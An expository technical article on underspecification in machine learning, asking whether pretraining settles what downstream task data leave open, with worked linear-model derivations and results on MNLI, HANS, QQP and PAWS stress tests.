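# Does large-scale pretraining resolve underspecification in downstream tasks?

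## Underspecification and two-stage training

A machine-learning pipeline is a procedure that takes in examples and returns a predictor, a function from inputs such as sentences or photographs to labels. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many predictors that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other inputs. Later work mostly takes this sense of the term from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), which first circulated in November 2020.

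Most developers no longer train a model from scratch for a single task. They start from a model pretrained on a large general collection of text or images and continue training it on their own, much smaller, dataset. On a common view, pretraining supplies what the task data leave open, so larger-scale pretraining should make underspecification fade. Judging that view requires defining precisely what the task data leave open.

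### Many predictors, one score

D'Amour and colleagues use the standard supervised learning setting. A developer fixes a class of functions $F$, such as those a neural network of a given shape can compute as its weights vary. Training examples $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $P$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label $y$, and the risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss, $R_P(f) = E_P[\ell(f(x), y)]$. The training pipeline searches $F$ for a predictor with low risk. The developer then tests that predictor on new examples from $P$, and its held-out accuracy is the share it labels correctly.

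The set $F^*$ of near-optimal predictors contains every predictor in $F$ whose risk on $P$ is close to the lowest attainable. For a modern network, $F^*$ is usually large. Held-out accuracy cannot rank its members, so the one the pipeline returns may depend on details unrelated to the task, such as the random seed used to initialize the weights.

D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Take $x + y + z = 6$ and $x = y$. Every triple $(t, t, 6 - 2t)$ solves both. A solver biased toward small values returns (2, 2, 2), and one biased toward zeros may return (0, 0, 6). Both answers are correct, and they differ only because of the solver. In machine learning, the examples correspond to the equations, and the tendencies of the training procedure, which researchers call its inductive biases, correspond to the solver. The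 analogy is loose because two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, which does no harm. Harm arises only when predictors agree on $P$ but disagree on other inputs that matter.

Another of their examples, an epidemic forecast, shows how much can depend on the choice. In the simplest model of contagion, infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While few people have caught it, the number of cases grows like $e^{(\beta - \gamma)t}$, so early data determine β − γ but barely constrain either rate on its own. For illustration, β = 0.5 with γ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 with γ = 0.05 (per day) fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, about 9% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 48% under the second.

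In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) try to quantify underspecification as a ratio of volumes, $vol(H')/vol(H)$. $H$ is the class of functions, and $H'$ is its largest subset whose members all have low training and validation risk but give different predictions on shifted data. The condition about shifted data distinguishes underspecification from the older notion of a Rashomon set, which contains all models with low risk on the original distribution. Taken literally, the definition requires any two members of $H'$ to disagree on nearly every shifted input, which is impossible for three predictors when there are only two labels. It is therefore more useful for explaining the idea than for measuring underspecification. In practice, Teney and colleagues look at how many models they can train side by side under a penalty that pushes them towards different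 features.

### Two reasons for failure under a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Surgical ink, an example D'Amour and colleagues also use, illustrates two ways a predictor can fail under such a shift. Doctors often draw on the skin around a worrying lesion before photographing it. The ink is a spurious feature for a skin-cancer classifier because it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general, since photographs that patients take at home have no ink.

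Suppose the ink carries information that the picture of the lesion lacks, because the doctor also felt the lesion and knew the patient's history. The predictor with the lowest risk on $P$ must then use the ink, and a predictor that ignores it has lower held-out accuracy. This is a structural failure, or misspecification, because the training objective favours the wrong predictor and $F^*$ contains no good one.

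Now suppose that the lesion's appearance settles the label just as well as the ink does. A predictor that relies on the lesion and a predictor that relies on the ink score the same, both belong to $F^*$, and nothing in the pipeline selects the first. This is a failure of underspecification. It leaves more room for a cheap remedy, because any extra source of information that tips the choice towards the good predictor will do, at no cost in held-out accuracy. (Statisticians also say "misspecified" of a function class too narrow to contain the true function, such as an epidemic model with the wrong equations. That usage will matter once below.)

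To tell misspecification from underspecification, researchers run the same pipeline many times, varying only its random choices. If the pipeline is misspecified, the predictors all share the defect because the training objective favors it. Predictors from an underspecified pipeline perform similarly on held-out data but differ in how much they show the defect. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language summary of the work by D'Amour and colleagues, describes underspecification as inconsistency that remains after developers have dealt with poor data and structural mismatch.

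Variation between runs proves that $F^*$ contains predictors that differ, but uniform results don't prove the opposite, since the random choices may reach only a small part of $F^*$. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call varying these choices a conservative indicator of underspecification. Teney and colleagues also observe that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models. When every run shares a defect, the decisive question is whether anyone can produce a predictor from the same class that scores as well without the defect.

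### Stress tests and the example of natural language inference

A stress test is a test set that shows which rule a predictor uses, which held-out accuracy cannot show. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate-cancer prediction, restates them. Testers can score the predictor separately on subgroups of the data, score it on data from a different distribution, or alter an input in a controlled way and check whether the output changes as it should.

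Natural language inference is the recurring example in this literature. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the predictor must answer entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, the dataset that most experiments use. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. The matched held-out set covers the same five genres, and the mismatched one covers the other five.

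A predictor can label some of these pairs correctly without any grasp of sentence structure by using a word-overlap rule, which predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support the rule and 261 counterexamples. In 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label those correctly with a second crude rule and keep the first.

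Counterexamples thus make up fewer than 7 in every 10,000 training pairs. If the held-out data have the same mix, a predictor that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Testing on new genres does not expose such a predictor either. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set.

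McCoy and colleagues therefore generated a stress test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), with 30,000 pairs built from templates. The word-overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the rule predicts entailment because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

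McCoy and colleagues tested four models, all with good MNLI scores. The models were almost always right on the half of HANS that agrees with the rule, but their accuracy on the other half was below 10% in most cases. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google and the best of the four on MNLI, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctor and the lawyer. Sentence difficulty does not explain the gap, since crowdworkers, who averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, did about as well on both halves. In *UNMASK* (2026), three ordinary training runs of BERT still averaged only 52.4% on HANS overall, and 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs that break the rule.

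BERT's failure on HANS is a case of underspecification. McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-like pairs. It then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. The same function class therefore contains a predictor that scores as well on MNLI without the defect. The same retraining lowered the MNLI accuracy of an older model that ignores word order from 72.4% to 66.0%. With any weights, that model cannot distinguish "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor", so its function class is misspecified in the statisticians' sense.

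Repeated training runs partly support this diagnosis. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. Yet all 100 copies failed on pairs with a passive premise, with accuracy between 0% and 4%. The retraining experiment suggests that BERT can overcome this failure without losing accuracy, even though its consistency across runs would, on its own, point to a structural defect.

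### The two stages

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a network on a very large general dataset, using a task that needs no human labels. BERT, for example, learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, while most later language models learn to predict the next word. The resulting weights, called a checkpoint, can be the starting point for training on many different tasks.

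In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer attaches a new final layer for the task and continues training from the checkpoint on labelled task data, usually adjusting all the weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with three passes through the training set. The same method has also been used on larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) describes a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights that was fine-tuned on MNLI in the same way and then stress-tested on HANS.

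Linear probing keeps the checkpoint frozen and trains only the new final layer. The features, meaning the numbers the frozen network computes from an input, stay fixed, and training on the task data sets only their weights. This shrinks the class of functions that training can reach, though several sets of weights may still fit the task data equally well.

Zero-shot use skips the second stage. The user describes the task in a prompt and the pretrained model answers. Few-shot use adds a few solved examples to the prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models with no training beyond pretraining. Zero-shot accuracy on MNLI and HANS was poor, a single example improved it markedly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Commercial models do better when prompted. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), GPT-4o scored 81.5% on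 MNLI and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 74.2%, both below a fine-tuned BERT.

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and pretraining and fine-tuning each have their own. The pretraining seed fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the general data. The fine-tuning seed fixes the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the task data. D'Amour and colleagues varied both for BERT, with 20 fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from one pretrained checkpoint, varying only the fine-tuning seed.

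### The claim about pretraining

Pretraining may supply the information that the task data lack. This seems plausible for BERT. MNLI has few pairs on which the word-overlap rule fails, but ordinary text is full of sentences whose meaning depends on who did what to whom, and a network must capture some of that information to predict missing words well. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite earlier evidence that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. They could not rule out that BERT outperformed the other three models on HANS because of the extra data it had seen.

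Their 0% on subject-object swaps is still a reason for caution. They concluded that BERT most likely had access to the distinction between subject and object, and that MNLI did not make clear how the distinction bears on inference. For pretraining to resolve underspecification, then, it must make the intended feature available, and fine-tuning must use that feature in preference to a spurious one that fits the task data equally well. Teney and colleagues reject the general claim that pretraining resolves underspecification, arguing that robust models often need task-specific knowledge that "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures".

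Pretraining could also change which predictor the pipeline returns without resolving the underspecification. Pretraining resolves it if the pipeline reliably returns the intended predictor from among those that fit the task data equally well. If the task data still leave the choice open, and the predictor depends on the contents of the pretraining corpus or the pretraining seed, the underspecification has moved to an earlier stage, which is better described as relocation.

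## How a pretrained starting point settles what the task data leave open

Someone who says that pretraining resolves underspecification may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

### Four meanings of "resolve"

In the strictest sense, pretraining resolves underspecification only if it shrinks $F^*$, the set of near-optimal predictors. Ordinary fine-tuning cannot do that. $F^*$ depends on the function class, the task distribution and the loss, and starting from a checkpoint and then adjusting all the weights changes none of these. Linear probing does shrink the set, because it freezes the features and so restricts the function class.

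A weaker meaning is consistency. Many predictors still fit, but the pipeline returns the same one, or several that behave alike, on every run.

A pipeline is correct if it returns the intended predictor, which only a stress test can show. A pipeline can be consistent without being correct. For example, McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 copies of BERT consistently failed on pairs with a passive premise.

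The last possibility is relocation, in which pretraining determines which of the solutions that fit the task data the model learns. Researchers can detect this only by holding the task data fixed and changing something about pretraining. A developer who has a single checkpoint and varies only the fine-tuning seed would see consistent results whether the underspecification had been resolved or relocated.

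If a pretraining corpus steers every downstream run towards the intended predictor, the choice of predictor has moved to pretraining and is also correct. Pretraining fully resolves underspecification only if downstream runs consistently reach the intended predictor, and still do so after changes that a developer might plausibly make to the pretraining run.

### The part of the starting weights that training cannot change

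In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) work out what a starting point can settle in logistic regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers $x$ with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The model has one weight per number, computes the score $w \cdot x$, and predicts +1 when the score is positive. Training minimizes the logistic loss

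$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x}\right)$$

by gradient descent from starting weights $w_{init}$, which are either random or the product of pretraining.

They assume that the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions, so some combination of the input numbers never varies in the training data. They also assume that the loss has a minimum. It would have none if some set of weights labeled every training example correctly, because doubling those weights would always lower the loss.

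The argument starts from the gradient:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y}{1 + e^{\,y\, w \cdot x}}\; x$$

Each term is a training input multiplied by a number, so the sum lies in $W$. A step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of that sum, so it changes only the part of the weights inside $W$ and leaves the part orthogonal to $W$ fixed. The orthogonal part doesn't affect training either, because the gradient depends on the weights only through their products with the training inputs, and the orthogonal part's product with every training input is zero. The part inside $W$ therefore follows the same path as it would without the orthogonal part.

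It remains to find where that path ends. The curvature of the loss in a direction $a$ is $\sum p(1-p)(a \cdot x)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the label +1 on input $x$. This is positive unless $a$ is orthogonal to every training input, and no direction inside $W$ is. Within $W$ the loss is therefore shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, $w_{ref}^*$, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches it from any start. The final weights are

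$$\hat{w} = w_{ref}^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{init}$$

where the last term is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to $W$. (In the published proof, the gradient lacks its minus sign and the update adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, so the two slips cancel.)

The first term depends only on the training data, so pretraining at any scale can affect only the second term, which matters only for inputs outside $W$.

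Cohen-Wang and colleagues generalize this into a distinction between two types of distribution shift. A shift is in-support if every input from the new distribution could reasonably have come from the training distribution. Their example is a classifier of cat and dog photographs, trained on data in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the proportions reverse, a model that relies on the setting will do badly, although the new data contain no new kind of photograph. A shift is out-of-support if it brings inputs that the training distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs show daylight. They predict that pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts, because the starting weights affect how a model extrapolates, but not with in-support shifts. Their experiments on images mostly support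 this prediction.

Many older categories of shift fit this division. Changes in the frequency of subgroups or labels are usually in-support, as are shifts that break a spurious correlation. Domain generalization, in which a model is tested on a new type of data, such as sketches instead of photographs, is nearly always out-of-support. Few natural shifts are purely in-support, since new data usually include some inputs that resemble the training data and some that don't.

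### An example with objects and backgrounds

A model with two input numbers shows what the theorem does and does not allow. The first number describes the object in a picture and the second its background, and each is either 1 or −1. In the training data the two always match. Nine in ten examples at (1, 1) are labeled +1, and nine in ten at (−1, −1) are labeled −1. The intended predictor uses the object.

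All the training inputs lie on the line through the origin and (1, 1), so $W$ is that line. The loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 0.9 to the label +1 at (1, 1), which requires a score of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The point on the line that gives this score is $w_{ref}^* \approx (1.10, 1.10)$. The difference between the two weights is the orthogonal part, which training leaves unchanged.

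| Starting weights | Final weights | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2.60, −0.40) | 2.20 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | (−0.40, 2.60) | 2.20 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 1.10) | 2.20 | 0 |

The three models give identical predictions on every input that resembles the training data, and each has a held-out accuracy of 90%. On a picture of the object against the wrong background, the model that started at (3, 0) gives the label +1 a probability of about 95%, the one that started at (0, 3) gives it about 5%, and the third gives both labels equal probability.

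In this example, the answer depends on which of the four meanings of "resolve" is used. Wherever a run starts, the predictors that fit are all those whose weights sum to 2.20. A developer who trains from scratch with small random weights gets scores at (1, −1) scattered around zero, so about half of the runs follow the object and half the background. If the developer instead starts every run near (0, 3), perhaps because backgrounds were the more useful feature in pretraining, the scores at (1, −1) all lie close to −3. Pretraining has then made the runs consistent but wrong. Pretraining also determines whether a run starts near (3, 0) or near (0, 3), so the underspecification has moved there.

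Suppose the training data also include counterexamples, in which the object appears against the wrong background. These lie at (1, −1), and nine in ten have the label +1. The training inputs no longer lie on one line, so no orthogonal part remains and the loss has a single minimum. The score must be 2.20 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so training converges to (2.20, 0) from every start. The counterexamples make the predictors that ignore the object fit worse, which pretraining could not do in any of the three runs.

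If training runs until it converges, the rarity of the counterexamples does not change the solution it reaches, but it does affect how precisely the data determine that solution and how long training takes to get there. With 100 counterexamples, the fitted score at (1, −1) has a standard error of about 0.33. The (1, −1) inputs move the weights in a direction that the other inputs do not affect, and the size of each step in that direction is proportional to their share of the data. With a step size of 0.1 on the average loss and counterexamples in 1% of the data, a run from (0, 3) takes about 2,300 steps to label (1, −1) correctly. If they make up 7 in 10,000 examples, roughly the rate at which MNLI examples contradict the word-overlap rule, the run needs about 33,000 steps. A run from (3, 0) labels the input correctly from the beginning. Real fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps,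 so the starting point can still determine the outcome even when the training data contain a few counterexamples.

Rare counterexamples also leave the task underspecified in practice. If counterexamples make up 1% of the data, a predictor that mislabels all of them loses only 0.8 percentage points of held-out accuracy, so it would count as near-optimal under a realistic tolerance for a large model. The theorem's claim that the data settle everything applies to the exact minimum, whereas underspecification concerns all predictors close to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard a shift with very rare counterexamples as close to out-of-support and expect pretraining to help to a limited extent.

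Counterexamples remove the influence of the starting point even when their effect is harmful. Suppose that only four in ten of the examples at (1, −1) had the label +1, because the label followed the background more closely than the object. Training would then converge to about (0.90, 1.30) from every starting point, and every model would label a picture of the object against the wrong background as −1. This is misspecification, since the predictor with the lowest risk relies on the spurious feature, and no starting point changes the result if training converges.

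The theorem is narrower than the distinction between types of shift that it inspired. It concerns whether an input lies in the subspace spanned by the training inputs, which is a weaker condition than being the sort of input the training distribution could produce. If the training data had contained pictures at (1, 0.9) as well as (1, 1), the two would span the whole plane, and the data would determine the score at (1, −1), even though no training picture looks like it. Deep networks need not extrapolate as rigidly as linear models, so the claim that pretraining guides their extrapolation rests more on experiments than on the theorem. Logistic regression also keeps the features fixed, whereas fine-tuning a two-layer network can distort the pretrained features.

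### Networks that learn features

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies a diagonal linear network, which learns features but is still solvable. The network computes a linear function $\beta \cdot x$, where each coefficient $\beta_d$ is the product of two weights, one in each layer. (A second pair of weights, with the opposite sign, lets a coefficient start at zero without getting stuck there.) It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression but learns them differently, because each coefficient changes at a speed proportional to the sum of the squares of its weights. The coefficients for which pretraining has built up large weights therefore change fastest.

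Their procedure imitates the usual practice of attaching a new final layer. They pretrain the network to zero error on one task and keep the learned first layer. They then reset every second-layer weight to a fixed size $\gamma$ and balance the two pathways so that every coefficient is zero when fine-tuning starts. Finally, they fine-tune the network on a regression task, again to zero error.

In plain linear regression, resetting the coefficients to zero would erase every trace of pretraining. Here the learning speeds preserve one. Anguita and colleagues prove that, among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, gradient descent with very small steps ends at those with the smallest total penalty. For a coefficient $\beta_d$ the penalty is

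$$q(\beta_d) = \frac{S_d}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 + (\beta_d/S_d)^2} + \frac{\beta_d}{S_d}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_d}{S_d}\right)$$

and all the influence of pretraining enters through the scale

$$S_d = c\,(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2$$

Here $\hat\beta_d$ is the coefficient that the network learned in pretraining, and $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number $\lambda$, between −1 and 1, compares the layers before pretraining, and a negative value means that the second layer started out larger. (The published formula amounts to $\gamma^2/2$ in place of $\gamma^2$. The earlier steps of its proof give $\gamma^2$, and the last step loses a factor of 2.)

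When $\beta_d$ is much smaller than $S_d$, the penalty is close to $\beta_d^2/(4S_d)$, so using a feature with a large $S_d$ adds little penalty. When $\beta_d$ is much larger, the penalty grows almost in proportion to $|\beta_d|$, which favours sparse solutions, which rely on few features. Since $S_d$ grows with $|\hat\beta_d|$, fine-tuning is biased towards features that mattered in pretraining.

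The picture example can be recast as regression with a target of 2.2 at (1, 1) and −2.2 at (−1, −1), so that any two coefficients that sum to 2.2 fit exactly. Among these fits, the penalty is smallest when its slope is equal for both features, which happens when $\beta_1/S_1 = \beta_2/S_2$. The network therefore divides the 2.2 between object and background in proportion to their scales. Suppose pretraining produced the coefficients (3, 0), with $c = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$. The scales are then about 3 and 0.002, and fine-tuning ends at (2.20, 0.00). Pretrained coefficients of (0, 3) lead to (0.00, 2.20) instead, the same reversal as in logistic regression.

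The influence of pretraining depends on settings unrelated to the pretraining data. With the pretrained coefficients still at (3, 0), raising $\gamma$ to 1 gives (1.76, 0.44), and raising it to 10 gives (1.12, 1.08). Returning $\gamma$ to zero and raising $c$ to 100 gives (1.10, 1.10), the same answer as with no pretraining. In both cases, a large constant outweighs the difference that pretraining made to the scales.

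Anguita and colleagues organize these possibilities into four regimes. They call a regime lazy when the penalty does not favor sparse solutions, as in networks whose hidden features barely change, and rich when the network learns a small set of features suited to the task.

| Regime | Penalty | Settings that produce it | Solutions that fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | close to the sum of $\lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | $\lambda$ near −1, $\gamma$ near 0 | few features, old or new |
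| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | close to the sum of $\beta_d^2/\lvert\hat\beta_d\rvert$ | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1 | any number of pretrained features |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | close to the ordinary squared norm | very large $c$ or $\gamma$ | small coefficients on many features |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | between these extremes | intermediate $\lambda$, small $c$ and $\gamma$ | a few of the pretrained features |

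No setting gives both the strongest preference for pretrained features and the strongest preference for sparse solutions. Anguita and colleagues show this with two measurements. The first is how fast the penalty grows with the fine-tuned coefficient, on a scale from 1 (sparse) to 2 (not sparse). The second is how the penalty changes with the pretrained coefficient, from 0 (no dependence) to −1 (full dependence). The two numbers always add up to between 1 and 2, so full dependence on pretraining requires a value of 2 on the first scale, where there is no preference for sparsity. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had earlier found that the sum is exactly 1 when the weights before pretraining are vanishingly small. Their penalty is a special case of the one Anguita and colleagues study.

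In the "pretraining-independent" regime, pretraining hardly affects average error, but it can still determine which of two features the network relies on when the task data cannot separate them. When $\lambda$ is close to −1 and $\gamma$ is zero, the penalty approaches $|\beta_1| + |\beta_2|$. In the picture example, every division of the 2.2 into two positive parts gives the same sum, so a small leftover term breaks the tie. That term still depends on the ratio $S_1/S_2$, and $\lambda$ cancels out of this ratio when $\gamma$ is exactly zero, so the network still relies on the pretrained feature.

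Counterexamples work in this model as they do in logistic regression. Adding the example (1, −1) with target 2.2 leaves (2.2, 0) as the only solution that fits, so the penalty no longer affects which solution is selected.

Which regime generalizes best depends on how the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are related. Anguita and colleagues calculate the error for random tasks in which a tenth of the features matter in pretraining. When the fine-tuning task uses entirely different features, the rich, pretraining-independent regime does best. When it uses exactly the same features, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime does best. When it uses a small subset of them, the rich, pretraining-dependent regime does best. The calculation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched its predictions.

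Tests on larger networks support parts of the theory. Anguita and colleagues pretrained the image network ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, with 50 random choices of classes. Fine-tuned accuracy improved when they made the early layers smaller before pretraining, and it fell when they enlarged all the weights. Individual settings did not always rank in the predicted order, though those differences were not statistically significant. They also did not control how many features the two tasks shared, so this experiment alone cannot confirm the explanation based on regimes.

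Lippl and Lindsey found that the regime varies with architecture. Shrinking all the weights of a pretrained ResNet-18 before fine-tuning improved its accuracy, and afterwards its internal representation showed the pattern expected of a network that reuses a subset of its pretrained features. A vision transformer showed that pattern without any rescaling, and scaling its weights up or down made it perform worse. Models with different architectures could therefore retain different amounts from the same pretraining data.

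### Keeping the pretrained predictor

Developers sometimes keep the pretrained predictor instead of resetting it, for example when the pretrained model can already attempt the task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses this case. Fine-tuning starts from nonzero coefficients $\beta^0$ and ends at the exact fit closest to them, with distance measured by a Bregman divergence. In the limit where the two layers are perfectly balanced, the leading part of this distance is a penalty on each coefficient. For a feature that pretraining did not use, the penalty is $|\beta_d|$. For a feature that it did use, the penalty is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign and $2|\beta_d|$ if the sign flips.

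At this order, the size of a pretrained coefficient does not affect the result, but its sign does. In the picture example, starting at (0.1, 0) and starting at (3, 0) both lead to (2.2, 0). If pretraining learned to recognize the object but with the opposite sign, fine-tuning starts at (−3, 0). The penalty for using the object is then twice that for using the background, and training ends at (0, 2.2). A checkpoint that contains the intended feature can thus push fine-tuning towards the spurious one if the pretraining task used the intended feature in the opposite way. Anguita and colleagues avoid this effect with a balancing step that removes the preference for inherited signs.

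Declèves and colleagues also calculate how many examples pretraining saves. Let $d$ be the number of features, $s$ the number that matter for the task, $m$ the number of those that pretraining missed or learned with the wrong sign, and $f_0$ the number of irrelevant features the network inherited. Without label noise, the number of examples needed for exact recovery is roughly proportional to $s + f_0 + m \log d$. With a million features, of which 20 matter, and no irrelevant ones inherited, this expression is about 296 if pretraining found none of the 20 and about 48 if it found 18 with the right sign.

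Irrelevant features inherited from pretraining are harder to remove. The penalty does not discourage the network from using any inherited feature, relevant or not. If the labels have no noise, enough data still remove the irrelevant ones, because a solution that uses them no longer fits. With noisy labels, the guarantee covers training that stops before it fits the noise. Such training recovers all the relevant features and adds no new irrelevant ones, but it may keep irrelevant ones from pretraining. Declèves and colleagues note that a larger sample does not in general remove these.

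These sample sizes, like the error curves of Anguita and colleagues, assume that input features vary independently, an assumption that a spurious correlation violates. With independent features, enough data will separate any two of them, and pretraining only reduces the amount needed. In the picture example, no number of examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would separate the object from the background. The penalties still apply there, because their derivation does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. They imply that the network will keep using whichever feature pretraining favoured, however much of the same data the developer collects.

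## Language models trained on misleading or ambiguous examples

In the linear models of Cohen-Wang, Anguita and their colleagues, counterexamples in the task data determine the final predictor if training runs long enough, and pretraining determines it when there are none. Researchers have tested language models in both situations. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and the models are small by current standards. Many use BERT or RoBERTa, which Facebook pretrained with BERT's architecture on about 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT.

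### A few counterexamples in the training data

Early tests suggested that pretrained models did better on HANS than models trained from scratch, without any method designed for the purpose. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tried to explain why. They used MNLI, with HANS as the stress test, and a second task, paraphrase identification. The training set for the second task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labelled by whether the two questions mean the same. Pairs that contain the same words nearly always mean the same, like "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". The stress test, PAWS, has 677 pairs, many of which share their words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question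 with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 passes through the training data, kept the version with the best held-out accuracy, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For comparison, they trained BERT from random weights and quoted earlier results for ESIM, an older network without this kind of pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI (held-out) | HANS (stress test) | QQP (held-out) | PAWS (stress test) |
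|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the two networks without pretraining perform at chance, while the pretrained models score from 62.5% to 77.1%, with gains from both larger models and more pretraining text. On PAWS, pretraining hardly helps, and BERT-base does worse than the same network trained from scratch. The scratch-trained BERT is also far behind on MNLI itself, so comparing it with the pretrained models does not compare members of $F^*$. The comparison shows that pretraining improves MNLI and HANS scores together, which is weaker than showing that it picks the better of two predictors that fit equally well.

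Tu and colleagues attribute the gain on HANS to the counterexamples in MNLI. They count 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 261 in the same data, presumably because they matched words differently.) To test this explanation, Tu and colleagues ranked all the neutral and contradiction pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, deleted pairs starting with the highest-ranked, and fine-tuned again. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of randomly chosen pairs.

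Deleting training pairs at random didn't change accuracy on HANS. Deleting the high-overlap non-entailment pairs lowered it steadily, and with 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pretrained models were near chance, no better than networks without pretraining. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell slightly later. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, some 35 times the 727 full counterexamples, so in most of the deleted pairs the premise contained many but not all of the hypothesis's words. The result shows that the pretrained models depended on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, but not that the 727 full counterexamples alone caused the effect.

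The length of fine-tuning matters for a related reason. BERT's held-out accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on high-overlap non-entailment pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT for fewer passes and measured 53.8% on HANS, nearly nine points lower, though MNLI accuracy differed by only half a point. The linear model was also slow to learn from rare counterexamples. A developer who stops fine-tuning once held-out accuracy levels off therefore stops too early, and cannot detect this from held-out accuracy.

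Tu and colleagues also examined why PAWS was harder for models. The relevant counterexamples are rarer in QQP, which has 247, than in MNLI, and they are also harder to learn from. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 11,990 pairs from HANS, every model soon reached 100% accuracy on the rest of HANS. With the same number of pairs from PAWS, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%. HANS sentences are generated from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complicated grammar, and accuracy fell as sentences got longer. The number of counterexamples a model needs thus depends on how difficult the intended distinction is for it.

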